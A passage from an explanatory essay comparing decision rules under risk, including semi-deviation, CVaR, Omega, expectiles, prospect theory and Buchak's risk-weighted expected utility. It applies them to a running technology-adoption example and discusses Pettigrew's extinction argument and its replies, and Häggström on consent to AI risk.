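Measuring shortfalls from the mean can cancel part of a gain. If Fast's best result rose from 150 to 250, its mean would rise by 25. But its other results would lie further below the mean, so at *k* = 1 its score would rise by only about 9. Fast would score higher than Hold at that *k* only if its best result exceeded about 865. With a fixed target of 0, the increase from 150 to 250 would raise Fast's score by the full 25, because it would create no new shortfall.

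A defender of the rule can argue that the mean already counts gains in full, and that the rule was only meant to stop a large upside from counting against an option. It does this less completely when it measures shortfalls from the mean rather than from a fixed target. People who want gains to count for more can use ratios that divide gains above a level by shortfalls below it.

### Does it matter in practice?

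Semi-deviation may not be worth the extra trouble if it ranks options in nearly the same order as volatility, which is what investors call the standard deviation of returns. Estrada tested this on the stock markets of 47 countries and on 65 industries, using monthly returns up to December 2024. He ranked them by volatility and by seven measures of downside risk, then scored how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order.

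With countries and industries together, the average correlation with volatility was 0.86, and the correlation for the semi-deviation below a return of 0 was 0.97. Volatility was less closely correlated with the size of the largest fall from a peak (0.71) and with how often an investor loses money (0.66). Among emerging markets alone, its correlation with the frequency of losses was only 0.29, too low to be statistically significant.

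One of the seven measures, value at risk, estimates the loss that an investor will exceed only rarely. Estrada calculated it from the mean and the standard deviation, assuming that returns follow a bell curve, so it was almost bound to correlate closely with volatility, and the correlation was 0.99. Without value at risk, the average correlation falls slightly, to 0.84. Estrada thinks volatility has serious limitations as a measure of risk, and he wanted to explain why investors keep using it, not to defend it.

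Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite an older comparison of more than 900 portfolios of American shares, in which selecting by mean and variance gave similar results to selecting by second-order dominance. The main difference was that the variance method kept some portfolios with low returns and little variation, which the dominance test eliminated. Investors who held these portfolios gave up returns to avoid variation, a milder form of refusing the free lottery ticket.

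The running example fits this pattern. Hold, Gradual and Fast have standard deviations of 0, 29.6 and 90.3, which rank them in the same order as their semi-deviations do. If the society used the standard deviation with a *k* about a third smaller, it would nearly always make the same choice.

The two measures diverge when results are lopsided. Oracle's shares had a yearly volatility of almost 92% from 1995 to 2004, and Estrada notes that most of it came from a gain of about 290% in 1999. Monthly returns on a whole country's market are rarely that lopsided, but the results of a new technology could be if it had a small chance of enormous benefit or of ruin. So the measures' agreement on broad stock markets is weak evidence that they would agree on such a technology.

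Semi-deviation is also hardest to estimate when results are lopsided. Suppose an activity yields 10 in most years but has a 1% chance each year of yielding −100. Its true semi-deviation is about 11. Twenty years of records have an 82% chance of containing no bad year, and an analyst who relied on them would then estimate a semi-deviation of 0.

The standard deviation would also be 0 in those records, so switching back to it would not help. It has an advantage only when results are roughly symmetrical, because the good years then indicate how bad the bad ones could be, and semi-deviation ignores that information. For a technology that a society can adopt only once, there are no records of good or bad results, so the semi-deviation can be no better than the judgments in the table.

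### Shortfalls without stated probabilities

Semi-deviation rules need probabilities to calculate both the mean and the shortfalls. If *k* = 0.5 and the other three scenarios are equally likely, the society should choose Fast when the probability of the Worst scenario is 0.1, Gradual when it is 0.25 and Hold when it is 0.4.

Analysts who don't want to state probabilities can use undesirable deviations, one of the robustness measures that McPhail and colleagues describe. They find an option's median result across the scenarios, then add up how far each result in the worse half falls below that median. Gradual's median is 10, halfway between 0 and 20, and its two worse results fall short by 30 and 10, for a total of 40. Fast's median is 15, and its shortfalls are 115 and 25, for a total of 140. Hold scores 0, the best possible score.

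McPhail and colleagues recommend this measure over the combination of mean and variance in one respect: it doesn't treat good and bad deviations alike. It also handles the lottery ticket better than semi-deviation. The results 0, 0, 0 and 100 have a median of 0, and none of them falls below it, so the windfall adds nothing to the penalty.

But the measure does not reward high results, so it favours any option that yields the same result in every scenario, even if that result is −100. It makes sense only alongside a measure of how good the results are. If the society scores each option as its median minus *k* times its undesirable deviations, Fast scores highest when *k* is below 0.05, Gradual when *k* is between 0.05 and 0.25, and Hold when *k* is above 0.25. Adding up the deviations also gives every scenario the same weight, so the objection about hidden probabilities applies here too.

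A windfall in one scenario makes the other results look worse when they are measured against the mean. The median has the opposite fault, since the windfall may have no effect at all. If Fast's best result rose from 150 to 1,000, its median would still be 15 and its undesirable deviations 140. A society that relied on these two numbers would have no more reason to choose Fast than before.

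## Other measures that treat gains and losses differently

Semi-deviation rules count gains only through the mean. Other measures leave gains out, divide them by losses, or add the two together with more weight on losses. These measures all need probabilities, so the examples below assume the four scenarios are equally likely.

### Measures that ignore gains

In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed using lower partial moments, introduced in the last section, as a family of risk measures. He used *a*, the power applied to each shortfall below the target, to represent a person's attitude to losses. Suppose the target is 0 and a society must choose between a sure loss of 50 and a coin toss that loses either 100 or nothing. If *a* is 2, the sure loss has a risk of 2,500 and the toss 5,000, so the society accepts the sure loss. If *a* is 0.5, the risks are about 7 and 5, so it chooses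 the toss.

*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) reports that 71% of 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe were risk seeking below the target when the possible losses were not ruinous. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64% switched to risk aversion. A power that fits preferences about ordinary business losses therefore does not reliably describe preferences about catastrophic ones.

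Subtracting *k* times Fishburn's risk from the mean gives the average of a utility function. This function leaves outcomes above the target unchanged and subtracts a penalty of *k* times the shortfall to the power *a* from each outcome below it. An expected utility maximiser could therefore use this rule for amounts of money, but not for numbers that are already utilities.

Value at risk, which banks use widely, is the smallest loss for which the chance of losing more is no more than a stated probability. With that probability set at 25%, it is 0 for Hold and Gradual and 10 for Fast. It would still be 10 if Fast's worst result were −10,000, so value at risk is a bad measure for anyone worried about ruin.

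Conditional value at risk does account for the size of the worst losses, because it averages the results in the worst part of the distribution. Stated as results, so that higher is better, the averages are:

| Option | Worst quarter | Worst half | Worst three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | −20 | −10 | 0 | 15 |
| Fast | −100 | −55 | −23 | 20 |

Averaging the worst quarter of outcomes is the same as maximin here, and averaging all of them is the same as expected utility. In between, Hold is best if the society averages less than the worst 75%, Gradual is best from 75% to about 94%, and Fast is best above that. If the society averages the worst half, Fast scores −55 however large its possible gains are.

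The average of the worst half also equals the lowest expected utility across all distributions that give no scenario more than twice its stated probability. For Fast, the least favourable of these puts 50% on the Worst scenario and 50% on the Poor one, which gives −55. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) describes a close connection of this kind between coherent risk measures and sets of alternative distributions. A society could therefore use the same rule either because it trusts its probabilities but minds bad outcomes more, or because it doesn't trust its probabilities.

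If extinction is worth 0 and the society averages only the worst fraction *q* of the distribution, the highest acceptable extinction risk is *q* times the limit under expected utility. Bostrom's 97% falls to 49% with the worst half and to about 5% with the worst twentieth. Conditional value at risk can therefore explain why someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for length of life would refuse a 20% risk, which semi-deviation could not, but only if she ignores most of the good outcomes.

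### Dividing gains by losses

An upper partial moment measures gains above a target, just as a lower partial moment measures shortfalls below one. It raises each gain to some power and averages the results across all scenarios, counting those without a gain as 0. With a power of 1, it is the average gain.

The Omega ratio, which Con Keating and William Shadwick introduced in 2002, divides the average gain above a target by the average loss below it. The upside potential ratio, which Frank Sortino and colleagues proposed in 1999, divides the same average gain by the square root of the average squared loss, so a few large losses count for more than many small ones. With a target of 0, the ratios are:

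| Option | Average gain | Average loss | Omega | Upside potential ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Gradual | 20 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | 47.5 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Both ratios favour Gradual over Fast, but neither can rank Hold, because 0 divided by 0 is undefined. This is a defect in a rule for deciding whether to adopt a technology, because the society needs another method to compare Hold with Gradual.

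An option with some gain and no loss has an infinite Omega, however small the gain. A plan that yields 1 in the Best scenario and 0 in the others would therefore rank above Gradual. It would also tie with a plan that yields 1,000 in three scenarios and 0 in the Worst. The problem remains if the plan has a small loss. For example, a plan that loses 1 in the Worst scenario, gains 10 in the Best and yields 0 in the others has an Omega of 10, although its mean is 2.25 compared with Gradual's 15.

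The ratios behave this way because they don't depend on scale. An option with a hundredth of Fast's gains and losses has the same Omega as Fast. Ignoring scale makes sense for an investor who can buy more of a small, safe gain until it becomes a large one, but a society can't adopt the same technology a hundred times.

Omega is more useful as a break-even weight. Gradual's Omega of 4 means that the society could count each unit of loss four times as heavily as a unit of gain before Gradual became no better than a sure 0. For Fast, the limit is 1.7. An option can have a high Omega even if it offers very little gain.

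The ranking also depends on the target. With any target above 12.5, Fast has a higher Omega than Gradual, because Gradual's modest gains then barely count as gains. Like the semi-deviation rule, the two ratios don't rank one large windfall above steadier gains with the same average.

### Giving losses a heavier weight

Subtracting avoids the trouble with division:

score = average gain − *λ* × average loss.

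Hold now scores 0, and very small gains produce very small scores. With a target of 0, Fast scores highest if *λ* is below about 1.22, Gradual if *λ* is between about 1.22 and 4, and Hold if *λ* is above 4.

Expectiles apply the same idea without a fixed target. An option's expectile is the level at which its average excess above that level equals *λ* times its average shortfall below it. If *λ* is 1, the expectile is the mean. If *λ* is 2, the expectile is 0 for Hold, about 6.7 for Gradual and −5 for Fast. Gradual's average excess above 6.7 is 16.7, twice its average shortfall of 8.3. In this table, the choice changes at the same values of *λ* as with the fixed target of 0.

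Every result affects the expectile, so a windfall raises it more than it raises measures that cut off the upper part of the distribution. If Fast's best result rose from 150 to 250, its expectile would rise from −5 to 11.7, and Fast would overtake Gradual. The average of the worst half of its results would not change. Grechuk and colleagues note that expectiles are also coherent when losses have the larger weight.

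The society still has to choose *λ*. Psychologists and economists have measured how heavily people weigh losses, and it's tempting to use their figure.

### What prospect theory describes

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory in the 1970s to explain how people actually choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. The theory has three main parts:

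1. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, with more weight on losses (loss aversion).
2. Each further unit matters less, whether it adds to a gain or to a loss. People therefore tend to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses, much as the managers did with losses short of ruin.
3. People replace probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and understate large ones.

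The 1992 estimates, which came from 25 graduate students, give a gain of *x* a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* a value of −2.25*x*^0.88. If the numbers in the table were amounts of money, the full theory with these estimates would score Hold at 0, Gradual at about 3 and Fast at about −14, so it would predict that people choose Gradual.

Later research has produced lower estimates of loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) summarises two other analyses with much lower estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies, while Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found 1.07 for lotteries whose gains and losses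 were of equal size and in no particular order.

This disagreement changes which option the simple score favours in the running example: 2.25, 1.955 and 1.31 all favour Gradual, but 1.07 favours Fast. However, the low estimates don't show that people would weigh a catastrophe so lightly, because experimenters can't offer participants a gamble on the collapse of their society. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records five studies with 2,001 participants that found no loss aversion for *small* amounts when gains and losses appeared symmetrically.

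The evidence on how people weight probabilities is more consistent in direction. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity to probability of 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion of this kind. In one common formula, the paper's averages give a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance about 96%. People who used these weights would exaggerate a remote chance of a windfall as much as a remote chance of ruin, which helps explain why someone might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

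These figures don't establish how a society should choose. A government has no reason to treat a 1% chance as if it were 4% just because people do, and it may have reason to correct them. Imai and colleagues found that the method of asking was the best single predictor of the estimates, although the theory implies that it shouldn't matter. They also cite an experiment in which Ryan Oprea found the same insensitivity to probability in choices that were just as complicated but involved no risk. In another experiment, Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider made the insensitivity disappear by showing people samples of outcomes that the experimenters had already described in full. These results suggest that the pattern arises partly from difficulty with the task, which people probably wouldn't want to build into policy.

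Loss aversion is harder to dismiss, because a person might stand by it after careful thought. But its effect depends on a reference point, which can change even when the outcomes don't. Suppose only Hold and Fast are available and the society gives losses a weight of 2.25. If it measures gains and losses from 0, Hold scores 0 and Fast −14, so it holds back. If years of promises have led it to expect 30, Hold scores −67.5 and Fast −63, so it adopts the technology at once. A developer could therefore change the decision just by raising expectations.

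Citizens may well suffer more from losing something than from never having had it. If so, the table's utilities should include that suffering, and adding loss aversion to the decision rule as well would count it twice. Risk-weighted expected utility offers a different justification for giving bad outcomes extra weight, one that doesn't depend on what people typically do.

### One function behind several measures

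In 2013 the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev published the risk quadrangle, a scheme that connects many of these measures. It starts from a "regret function", which measures the displeasure that a loss itself causes. This differs from regret in the minimax regret rule, which compares an option with the best alternative.

Let *X* be an option's loss, with gains as negative losses, and let *v* be the regret function. A society can set aside a sure amount *d* in advance, so that *v* applies only to the loss beyond that reserve. Then

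risk = the lowest value, over all *d*, of *d* + the average of *v*(*X* − *d*);

deviation = risk − the average loss.

Suppose each unit of loss beyond the reserve causes 2 units of displeasure, and any better result causes none. If the society chooses Fast and sets aside 10, the loss in the Worst scenario exceeds the reserve by 90. That causes 180 units of displeasure, or an average of 45 over the four scenarios. The reserve plus the average displeasure is 55, and no other reserve gives a lower total. Fast's risk is therefore 55, which is also the average of its worst half of outcomes with the sign reversed. Its average loss is −20, so its deviation, which is its risk minus its average loss, is 75.

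The shape of *v* determines how the measures treat gains:

- The function in this example gives no credit for results better than the reserve.
- If *v*(*x*) = *x* + *cx*², the risk is the average loss plus *c* times the variance, so an unusually large gain can count against an option.
- If *v* is exponential, results better than the reserve earn some credit, but only up to a limit. With a scale of 50, this gives the same certainty equivalents as the curved utility function in the section on expected utility, so Gradual is again the best option.

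A society that uses the scheme must therefore state how much it values a good surprise. It also gets deviation and risk measures that reflect the same attitude, instead of choosing them separately.

Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, use this scheme to choose among 50 possible sensor sites in a simulated channel. A contaminant enters upstream in an unknown pattern, and they want to use the measurements to predict its concentration at 20 places downstream. They apply a deviation measure to the uncertainty about each place, then use one risk measure to combine the results across places and another to combine them across the readings the sensors might return.

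The choice of measures changed the design. Using ordinary averages at both later steps put the most weight on one sensor, while concentrating on the worst places or readings put it on another. A design that was best for one attitude to risk scored up to 20–25% worse than the optimum under another. Whether the design aimed to predict the downstream concentration or to learn about the source mattered more than the attitude to risk, which had less effect when the contaminant spread mainly by diffusion.

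Jakeman and colleagues recommend that people who can't agree on an attitude find the best design under each one and compare the designs. This is also good advice for choosing between Hold, Gradual and Fast, though their problem is easier in two ways. Their model supplies the probabilities, and a public authority that fears contamination has little reason to reward unusually clean water.

### The measures compared

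At the settings in the table below, Hold is best or tied for best under the measures that ignore gains, and Gradual is best under those that count them. Fast is best only at milder settings, such as a *λ* below 1.22 for the expectile.

| Measure | Inputs besides results and probabilities | Treatment of gains | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-target risk alone | Target of 0, a power | Ignores them | Hold |
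| Value at risk | 25% chance of a larger loss | Ignores them | Hold and Gradual tie |
| Conditional value at risk | Worst half | Ignores results outside the worst half | Hold |
| Omega ratio | Target of 0 | Divides the average gain by the average loss | Gradual, but Hold has no score |
| Upside potential ratio | Target of 0 | Divides the average gain by a measure that stresses large losses | Gradual, but Hold has no score |
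| Expectile | *λ* of 2 | Gives them half the weight of shortfalls | Gradual |
| Prospect theory | Reference point of 0, 1992 estimates | Values them less than losses and exaggerates small chances of them | Gradual, as a prediction |
| Risk from an exponential regret function | Scale of 50 | Gives them limited credit | Gradual |

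## Risk-weighted expected utility, and choosing for other people

Prospect theory gives losses extra weight because people do so when they choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight, even if a person's utilities already reflect how bad they are. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this attitude to risk with a function *r*.

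### Weighting each improvement

To score an option, the society lists its results from worst to best as *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on. It starts with the worst result, since it is sure to get at least that. It then adds each step up to the next result, weighted by *r* of the probability of getting at least that much:

score = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *p*₂ is the probability of a result at least as good as *u*₂. The function *r* rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the person is cautious.

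In the running example with equal probabilities, Gradual is certain to yield at least −20. It has a 3/4 chance of at least 0 (20 better), a 1/2 chance of at least 20 (another 20 better), and a 1/4 chance of 60 (another 40 better). Squaring these chances gives weights of 9/16, 1/4 and 1/16, so Gradual scores −20 + (9/16 × 20) + (1/4 × 20) + (1/16 × 40) = −1.25.

| Option | *r*(*p*) = *p* | *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 | *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
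|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | 15 | 5.1 | −1.25 |
| Fast | 20 | −10.1 | −30 |

Fast scores highest if the exponent is below about 1.1, Gradual if it is between about 1.1 and 1.9, and Hold if it is higher. Two earlier rules are limiting cases. Maximin gives no weight to any improvement that is less than certain, and averaging the worst half of the results gives no weight to improvements with a probability of 50% or less.

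With an exponent of 2, the worse side of a coin toss counts three times as much as the better side. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half is "not unreasonable" but close to the limit. Weighting the worse half five times as much corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

### What a curved utility function can't explain

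A single choice couldn't reveal whether Ann and Bob, who both preferred a sure 100 to a coin toss, were cautious because of their utilities or because of their decision rule. A pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953 can separate the two. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the four gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
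| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of *v*. Under expected utility, preferring B to A requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*v*, so *v* must be below 1.1. Preferring C to D requires 0.1*v* > 0.11, so *v* must be above 1.1. No utility function fits both preferences.

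Buchak's theory allows both preferences. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *v* = 2, B scores 1 and A scores 0.99, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.012. Under this *r*, a one-point drop in the chance of winning something matters more near certainty. Going from B to A lowers that chance from 100% to 99% and reduces its weight by about two percentage points, while going from D to C lowers it from 11% to 10% and reduces its weight by only about 0.2 points.

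### Whether such caution is rational

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), Buchak replies to the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

Pettigrew also argued that expected utility theory can capture these preferences. One way, which Mogensen traces to Raiffa, is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Someone who draws ticket 100 after choosing A has given up a guaranteed million and may regret it. Her "nothing" is then worse than the "nothing" she could get from C, and the contradiction disappears. This works if people would feel that regret. But if an analyst can always make choices fit the theory by redescribing the outcomes, the theory rules out little.

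Briggs objected that followers of Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Hold and Gradual have the same outcome in the Poor scenario, so by Savage's argument a society choosing between them can ignore that scenario. Under Buchak's theory, how good that shared outcome is can change the choice. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², Hold scores higher than Gradual (0 versus −1.25). If both options yielded 60 in the Poor scenario instead, Gradual would score higher (12.5 versus 3.75). The society would therefore have to work out exactly how well off it would be in the Poor scenario before choosing.

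A defender can answer that the change does affect how risky the options are. Hold originally guaranteed 0, but after the change it is a gamble too, so it no longer has the appeal of certainty. Buchak argues that neither critic's argument succeeds, though she accepts that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Having to fill in every cell of the table is a considerable drawback for a society facing deep uncertainty.

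### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew later used Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor who could support either of two charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Without a donation, the possible futures are:

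| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of one person's life at an extraordinary level of well-being. The long futures have ten billion people living at any time for a billion years, and Pettigrew assumes that the worst lives can be as bad as the best are good. Either charity would change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the other probabilities adjusting in proportion. (His text says one in ten thousand, but his formulas use the smaller figure.)

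Under expected utility, giving to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy life-years, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 life-years. But under risk-weighted expected utility with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the order reverses, so that the Quiet End Foundation is best, doing nothing is second, and the Happy Future Fund is worst.

The reversal happens because *r* shrinks the small chance of the best future and enlarges the small chance of the worst. The long happy future has a probability of 0.00001 but a weight of only about 0.00000003. The long miserable future has a probability of 0.0000001 but a weight of 0.00000015. Expected utility gives the happy future a hundred times as much weight as the miserable one, but here the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. In Pettigrew's model, the reversal occurs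 at an exponent of about 1.4. An exponent of 1.5 represents moderate caution, since a person with that exponent would be indifferent between seeing 35 new species of bird for certain and a 50% chance of seeing 100.

Pettigrew finds that no change in the probability of extinction would overturn his result at an exponent of 1.5 or more, but other changes could. If art, science and other achievements multiplied the value of the happy future by 8, the result would still hold at an exponent of 1.6 but not at 1.5. The result also becomes less secure if the charities spend part of their money on improving whatever future there is.

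The 1 in 100,000 matters most, however. Suppose the long happy future had a 10% chance and the long miserable one 0.1%, still a ratio of a hundred to one. At an exponent of 1.5, the happy future would count for about 20 times as much as the miserable one, and the donor should help prevent extinction. At that ratio, the same conclusion holds whenever the happy future's probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000, or about 1% at an exponent of 2. Pettigrew's argument therefore applies only to someone who is pessimistic about reaching the best future as well as averse to risk.

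### Choosing for people with other attitudes

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader has to decide for the group without consulting the others, and if she falls, they all fall. All eight agree on how good the summit would be, how bad an injury would be, and how likely each is, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take the group down, although the other five would go on.

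Buchak argues that when people choose for someone else, they should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Since nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious, and that climate policy should come close to what the precautionary principle recommends.

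Pettigrew considers Buchak's principle too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk is enough to rule it out. He would instead average everyone's attitudes to risk, giving cautious people more weight than their numbers alone would, and he would do this only when the choice could harm someone. A traveller may therefore book a holiday that could turn out good or wonderful without first asking whether her companion would prefer one that is sure to be very good.

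The two principles can lead to different choices in the running example. Suppose some members of the society use *r*(*p*) = *p* and others, who are more cautious, use *r*(*p*) = *p*². Averaging their functions gives each option the average of its two scores. With equal weights, Gradual scores about 6.9, Hold 0 and Fast −5. Gradual scores highest as long as the cautious group has between about 15% and 92% of the weight. If the society doesn't know its members' attitudes, Buchak's default leads to Hold.

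Many people are cautious about risk, and Pettigrew expects future people will be too. An average that favours the cautious might therefore require everyone to support the Quiet End Foundation, including people who don't mind risk. He doesn't ask anyone to act on this, and says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the premises.

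### Replies to Pettigrew

The philosophy journal *The Monist* published Pettigrew's article in 2024 together with a reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024). The reply's most practical objection is that hastening extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future, even for a very cautious donor. She could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming instead. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making a good or middling future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. Pettigrew's model omits this option because it doesn't include a charity that works only on misery.

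They also doubt that a peaceful end is possible. People want children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect to succeed. The realistic routes to extinction involve war and other disasters, which could leave survivors in the misery the donor wanted to prevent. This seems a decisive objection to acting on the argument, but it doesn't show whether a cautious person should be glad or sorry if humanity ended painlessly.

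Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue instead that the hikers' leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also fits the case of a patient who agrees to a risky but beneficial operation. The surgeon may go ahead without knowing how cautious the patient is, whereas Pettigrew's principle seems to count against operating because the patient might be very cautious. If consent is what matters, the hikers' case gives no reason to adopt anyone else's *r*.

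Choices that affect who will exist raise a further difficulty. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties, with even chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in her stable thirties, who would certainly have a satisfied life. The first child would grow up cautious, and the second would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

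Mogensen raises a related problem about what it means to respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences about Allais's lottery. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and another gives her A and him D. Both prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Someone who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between them. To favour the policy that both people prefer, she has to care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Pettigrew's argument is aimed at utilitarians, who by definition care only about how good the outcomes are.

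Pettigrew answered in 2023 that people are entitled to a say in which function *r* the chooser uses, but not in the choice itself. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because the two policies have equal scores under every possible *r*, so a chooser who picked the policy that neither person wanted couldn't defend it by pointing to their attitudes to risk. Mogensen's argument is stronger, since it would be strange to consult people about those attitudes and then ignore what they both want.

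The alternative is to score each person's prospects separately, using her own attitude to risk, and then add up the scores. That works for a fixed population but not when some people may never be born, because a person's score depends on her welfare in every scenario, and they have no welfare in the scenarios where they don't exist. Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have a welfare of zero. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem but leave out nearly everyone in the distant future.

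He also tests a principle that groups scenarios by who exists in them and scores each group before combining them. Under this principle, adding a person with a life worth living to one scenario of a gamble lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because grouping scenarios changes a risk-weighted score, although it doesn't change expected utility. For example, if the society scored Gradual's two bad scenarios together and its two good ones together, and then combined the results, it would get −3.75 instead of −1.25.

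These replies undermine the claim that respect for future people requires everyone to be cautious. They don't apply to someone who is cautious because of her own attitude to risk. For her, the answer depends mostly on the probabilities and on whether she can prevent misery directly.

### Aversion to suffering

A person can also fear a long miserable future because she believes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. This is a moral view about what outcomes are worth, and she can hold it while maximising expected utility. Moral views are called downside-focused if in practice they prioritise making very bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if they prioritise making very good ones more likely. Even someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight may put most of her effort into preventing misery if she thinks that is easier than bringing about a utopia.

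The difference between this view and Buchak's shows when there is no uncertainty. If it is certain that 99% of people will flourish and 1% will suffer terribly, there is only one possible outcome, so *r* has no effect. A strongly downside-focused person may still think it would be better if that future never came about.

In the running example, she would change the numbers in the table. If she thought every loss was three times as bad as stated, Fast's expected utility would fall from 20 to −35 and Gradual's from 15 to 5, so she would choose Gradual without any extra caution. In Pettigrew's example, she would favour the Quiet End Foundation under ordinary expected utility if she thought misery was more than a hundred times as bad as the greatest happiness is good.

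The two concerns can also favour opposite actions. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 100 and −100, the gamble scores −2 for each planet, so a cautious humanity would rather end its own civilisation. It could first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there too, with a 50% chance of success. Someone who wants to prevent suffering has a reason to wait, but under Buchak's theory waiting lowers the score from −2 to −15.5. This is because the possibility of two empty planets, which ranks between the best and worst outcomes, reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. This counts against the theory, because it is hard to see why a chance to prevent a gamble that humanity considers unacceptable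 should make things worse.

A downside-focused person need not work towards extinction either. She may think she has a duty to respect other people's lives and plans as well as a duty to reduce suffering. She also has reason to cooperate with people who hope for a great future. Both sides can support work that makes the worst futures less likely without preventing the good ones.

### Who may accept a gamble for everyone

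Even if everyone used the same decision rule, someone would still have to decide for everyone else. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers refuse. Häggström compares the driver, who asked his passengers first, with a company about to release a powerful new AI model. He notes that the possible benefits and losses are both far greater in the company's case, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk.

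The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. The break-even formula gives a limit of 2% if success would make the future about 2% better, or about 4% better with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but he thinks current risks are in double-digit percentages, well above it, and that developers should have to show otherwise. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

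Caution on other people's behalf doesn't by itself rule out such gambles. With Bostrom's life expectancies, an exponent of 2 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 83%, and Buchak's approximate limit of 2.6 lowers it to about 75%. Someone who accepted those life expectancies but refused a 20% risk would need an exponent of about 16. Objections to launching at such risks therefore need other grounds, such as the value of future generations or the lack of consent.

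Medical ethics requires informed consent, but Häggström concludes that this standard doesn't suit projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would block almost every large project and stop technological progress. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call it informed consent if some people had no veto. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks no country has held such an election. In his later review of Bostrom's paper, he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

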